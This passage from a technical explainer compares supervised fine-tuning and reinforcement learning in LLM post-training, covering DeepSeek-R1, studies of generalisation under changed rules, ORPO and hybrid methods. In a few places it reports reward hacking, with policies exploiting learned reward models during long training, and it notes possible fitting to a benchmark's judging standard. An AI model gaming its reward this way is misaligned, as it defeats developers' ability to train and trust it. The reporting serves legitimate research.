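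The result shows that a strong pretrained model can improve without the demonstration stage when a program can check its answers. It provides no evidence that a reward model fitted to comparisons would have worked as well. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training.

### Why R1 began with examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the two main languages of its pretraining data. A reward for correct answers does not discourage either problem. R1-Zero also performed poorly on writing tasks and general questions.

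For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. A second round of supervised fine-tuning added writing and other general tasks, using about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The last stage of reinforcement learning combined verifiable rewards with learned ones.

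The table gives scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, with a correction for length.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | First examples only | Then reasoning RL | Then more fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
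| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The closest thing here to a test of the demonstration stage is the comparison between R1-Zero and R1 after its first round of reinforcement learning. Both started from the same pretrained model, but only R1 was trained on demonstrations first. At that point, R1 did worse than R1-Zero in both mathematics competitions but much better at programming and following instructions.

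Guo and colleagues had predicted a drawback of this kind. They argue that human solutions often leave out the steps where a person checks or reconsiders, so imitating them can limit what a model discovers. But the examples may not fully explain the lower mathematics scores, because the two runs also differed in other ways. For example, R1's training included an extra reward for the share of words in the target language, and a separate experiment showed that this reward slightly lowered performance.

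The need for a language reward also suggests that the examples had not stopped R1 from mixing languages. Even in the last stage, R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, especially when the training prompts came in several languages.

The last stage brought the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Its reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant. The researchers used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the policy to exploit them. R1's score on another benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using that benchmark's prompt format, so some of the increase may come from training toward the benchmark's standard.

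Guo and colleagues say that for tasks without a reliable check, they had human annotators create supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. Demonstrations are more valuable for these tasks because developers can't safely let the policy move far from its starting point.

### When a pretrained model gives nothing to score

R1-Zero's success depended on its pretrained model. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and every run failed. The task was a text version of a card game in which the player combines the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. The model's answers were long and rambling, and the checking program could not extract an equation from them, so the model received no useful reward. Chu and colleagues see no conflict with DeepSeek's result,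 since the two teams used different pretrained models.

The effect of skipping demonstrations depends on the task as well as the model. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of task. It used reinforcement learning without demonstrations for mathematics and instruction following. The mathematics run raised accuracy on AIME 2026 from 6.5% to 25.8%. A separate instruction-following run raised the IF-Eval score from 46.0 to 86.2 but reduced accuracy on AIME to zero.

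The same pretrained model failed when it had to search Wikipedia to answer questions, a task that requires commands in a strict format that a program can read. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations made valid commands less common and caused more responses to run into the length limit, though Wang and colleagues show this only as training curves. When they fine-tuned the model on filtered examples before using reinforcement learning, its score on Natural Questions rose from 13.3 to 49.9.

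Demonstrations taught the model how to make an attempt that the program could score, much as they taught WebGPT to use browser commands. Wang and colleagues did not measure the minimum number of demonstrations needed.

They also found that supervised fine-tuning typically changed the model's weights 3 to 7 times as much as reinforcement learning did. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning establishes valid behaviour and reinforcement learning refines it. The size of a change also depends on the learning rate and the number of updates, so this measurement alone only weakly supports that conclusion.

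### When the rules change

In their main experiment, Chu and colleagues took a model that had already learned from demonstrations and trained it further with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with PPO, using the same amount of computation for each. They then changed the rules of the task.

In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions during training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The researchers also changed what the model saw by switching from black to red cards or from New York to other cities. The table gives success rates in percent, except for the navigation tests with changed rules, where it gives the accuracy of each step.

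| Test | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

In every test, reinforcement learning helped and more supervised fine-tuning hurt. The gains with new card values were small, however, and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checking program. In the text version, training with a single attempt improved the score under the new values by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points when training allowed up to ten attempts.

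The supervised baseline was at a disadvantage because its demonstrations all followed one rule, which let the model reproduce them without reading the rule in the prompt. Other researchers closed a similar gap in decision-making tasks by varying the training prompts and adding worked reasoning. In the image version of the card game, the supervised model also did poorly under the original rule. Chu and colleagues tried to tune it, but none of ten more runs with different settings improved much. Because this model hadn't learned the original task well, it is a poor test of whether imitation transfers.

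*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, looks for the explanation in the training data and proposes filtering the examples to narrow the gap. It also cites earlier work in which relatively small models reasoned better after fine-tuning on another model's answers than after reinforcement learning. The comparison by Chu and colleagues is therefore strong evidence against prolonged imitation of narrow data, but weaker evidence against imitation in general.

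### Supervised scores and the final model

A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning can't simply pick the supervised model with the best score. Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a checkpoint they had deliberately fine-tuned for too long. Reinforcement learning didn't restore the model's performance when the rules changed, and the model kept applying the rule from training.

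GRPO's formula suggests one reason a high score can mislead. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never solves the second, while another solves each 45% of the time. The first model has the better average, at 50%. But all 16 answers in each of its groups earn the same reward, so GRPO can't improve it. The second model's groups almost always contain both right and wrong answers, so training can improve it on both problems.

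The two real models compared in *When RL Fails after SFT* differed in the same direction. The share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts should therefore be a better guide to what reinforcement learning can build on.

A model can get the right answer for a bad reason, such as a lucky guess, and reinforcement learning will still reward it. For open-ended requests, developers would need a reliable way to tell which attempts had succeeded.

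### One loss for demonstrations and comparisons

Other researchers have tried to keep both kinds of teaching while removing the boundary between the stages. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, trains a pretrained model on comparisons with a single loss:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta = \frac{p_\theta}{1-p_\theta}$$

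Here $p_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to an answer's tokens, so long answers aren't penalised for their length. The first term is the imitation loss on the preferred answer, and the second trains the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. ORPO balances the two terms with $\lambda$ and uses no reference policy.

The imitation term guards against DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both answers. In the earlier example, the preferred answer fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.005. If each answer is a single token, ORPO's second term falls by 0.60 before it is multiplied by $\lambda$, but the imitation term rises by 0.69. The total loss therefore rises unless $\lambda$ is above 1.15.

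ORPO drops the separate demonstration stage and instead treats every preferred answer as a demonstration. One term of its loss trains the model to reproduce these answers, so a pretrained model can learn the format of an answer even when both answers in a pair share it. The DPO runs by Raghavendra and colleagues seem to have lacked such a term.

A useful test of ORPO needs two baselines. Comparing ORPO with a model trained only to imitate the preferred answers would show what the rejected answers add. Comparing it with a model trained on the same data by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO would show whether merging the stages helps. Each baseline needs as much tuning as ORPO gets, since the two-stage recipe has a separate learning rate and number of passes for each stage, plus DPO's $\beta$.

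### One reward for demonstrations and comparisons

In the standard recipe, the reward model learns nothing directly from the demonstrations. Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 to learn one reward from both sources. In simplified form, the method looks for the reward $r$ that maximises

$$w \log \pi_r(y^D \mid x) + \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y^D$ is a demonstrated answer and $w$ is the weight on demonstrations. The policy $\pi_r$ is the best one for that reward under a KL penalty. The second term is the usual Bradley–Terry fit. The first asks for a reward under which a good policy would have produced the demonstrations.

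The formula for the best policy shows how the demonstrations affect the reward. The logarithm of $\pi_r(y^D \mid x)$ equals $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^D \mid x) + r(x,y^D)/\beta - \log Z(x)$. Its gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters $\phi$ is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\nabla_\phi\, r(x,y^D) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}\nabla_\phi\, r(x,y)\Big]$$

Training thus raises the score of the demonstrated answer and lowers the scores of the answers the policy currently produces. Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15 to three possible answers, and each answer has its own adjustable score. If a person demonstrates the third answer and $\beta = 1$, the push on the three scores is −0.67, −0.18 and +0.85.

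A demonstration therefore works much like a comparison in which the person's answer beats the policy's. Ibarz and colleagues had generated labels on the same assumption in their Atari experiments. The assumption fails in the same way when the policy writes better answers than the person. The comparisons can then correct the reward if they cover such answers and $w$ is not too large.

Joint learning also has to update the reward as the policy changes, so it keeps drawing new samples from the policy. If it beats a recipe with a frozen reward model, the advantage might come from those updates rather than from the demonstrations. A fair baseline would keep the stages separate, use the same demonstrations and comparisons, and retrain its reward model equally often.

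### Switching within a single training run

Jiang and colleagues survey a larger family of methods that combine imitation with reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers. One method uses reinforcement learning when the policy's success rate is above a threshold and returns to demonstrations when the rate falls below it. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the hardest questions.

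Another approach gives the policy the beginning of a demonstrated solution and lets it write the rest. The policy learns the given part by imitation and the rest by reinforcement learning. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If it receives the first seven steps, its success rate rises to 12.5%, and 88% of groups contain a success.

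This method uses demonstrations for exploration, as in the Atari games, while limiting how much of the person's solution the policy copies. Developers can provide less of the solution as the policy improves. The method works best when a solution has ordered steps and a result that can be checked. The opening sentence of a person's short story would help less, because many different continuations could be good and no program can check which ones are.

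Some researchers also add imitation to preference training to reduce over-optimisation. Jiang and colleagues describe work from 2024 that does this by adding a supervised loss to DPO. The supervised loss limits how far comparisons can move the policy, and it stays active after the policy has learned to produce acceptable answers.

Jiang and colleagues argue from such results that imitation and reinforcement learning strengthen each other and should not simply alternate. Their survey collects the designs and reported benefits of these methods, but it doesn't rerun the methods against a common two-stage baseline. Several of the methods target reasoning problems, where a program can check the answer, so like R1-Zero they provide little evidence about merging demonstrations with human comparisons on open-ended requests.
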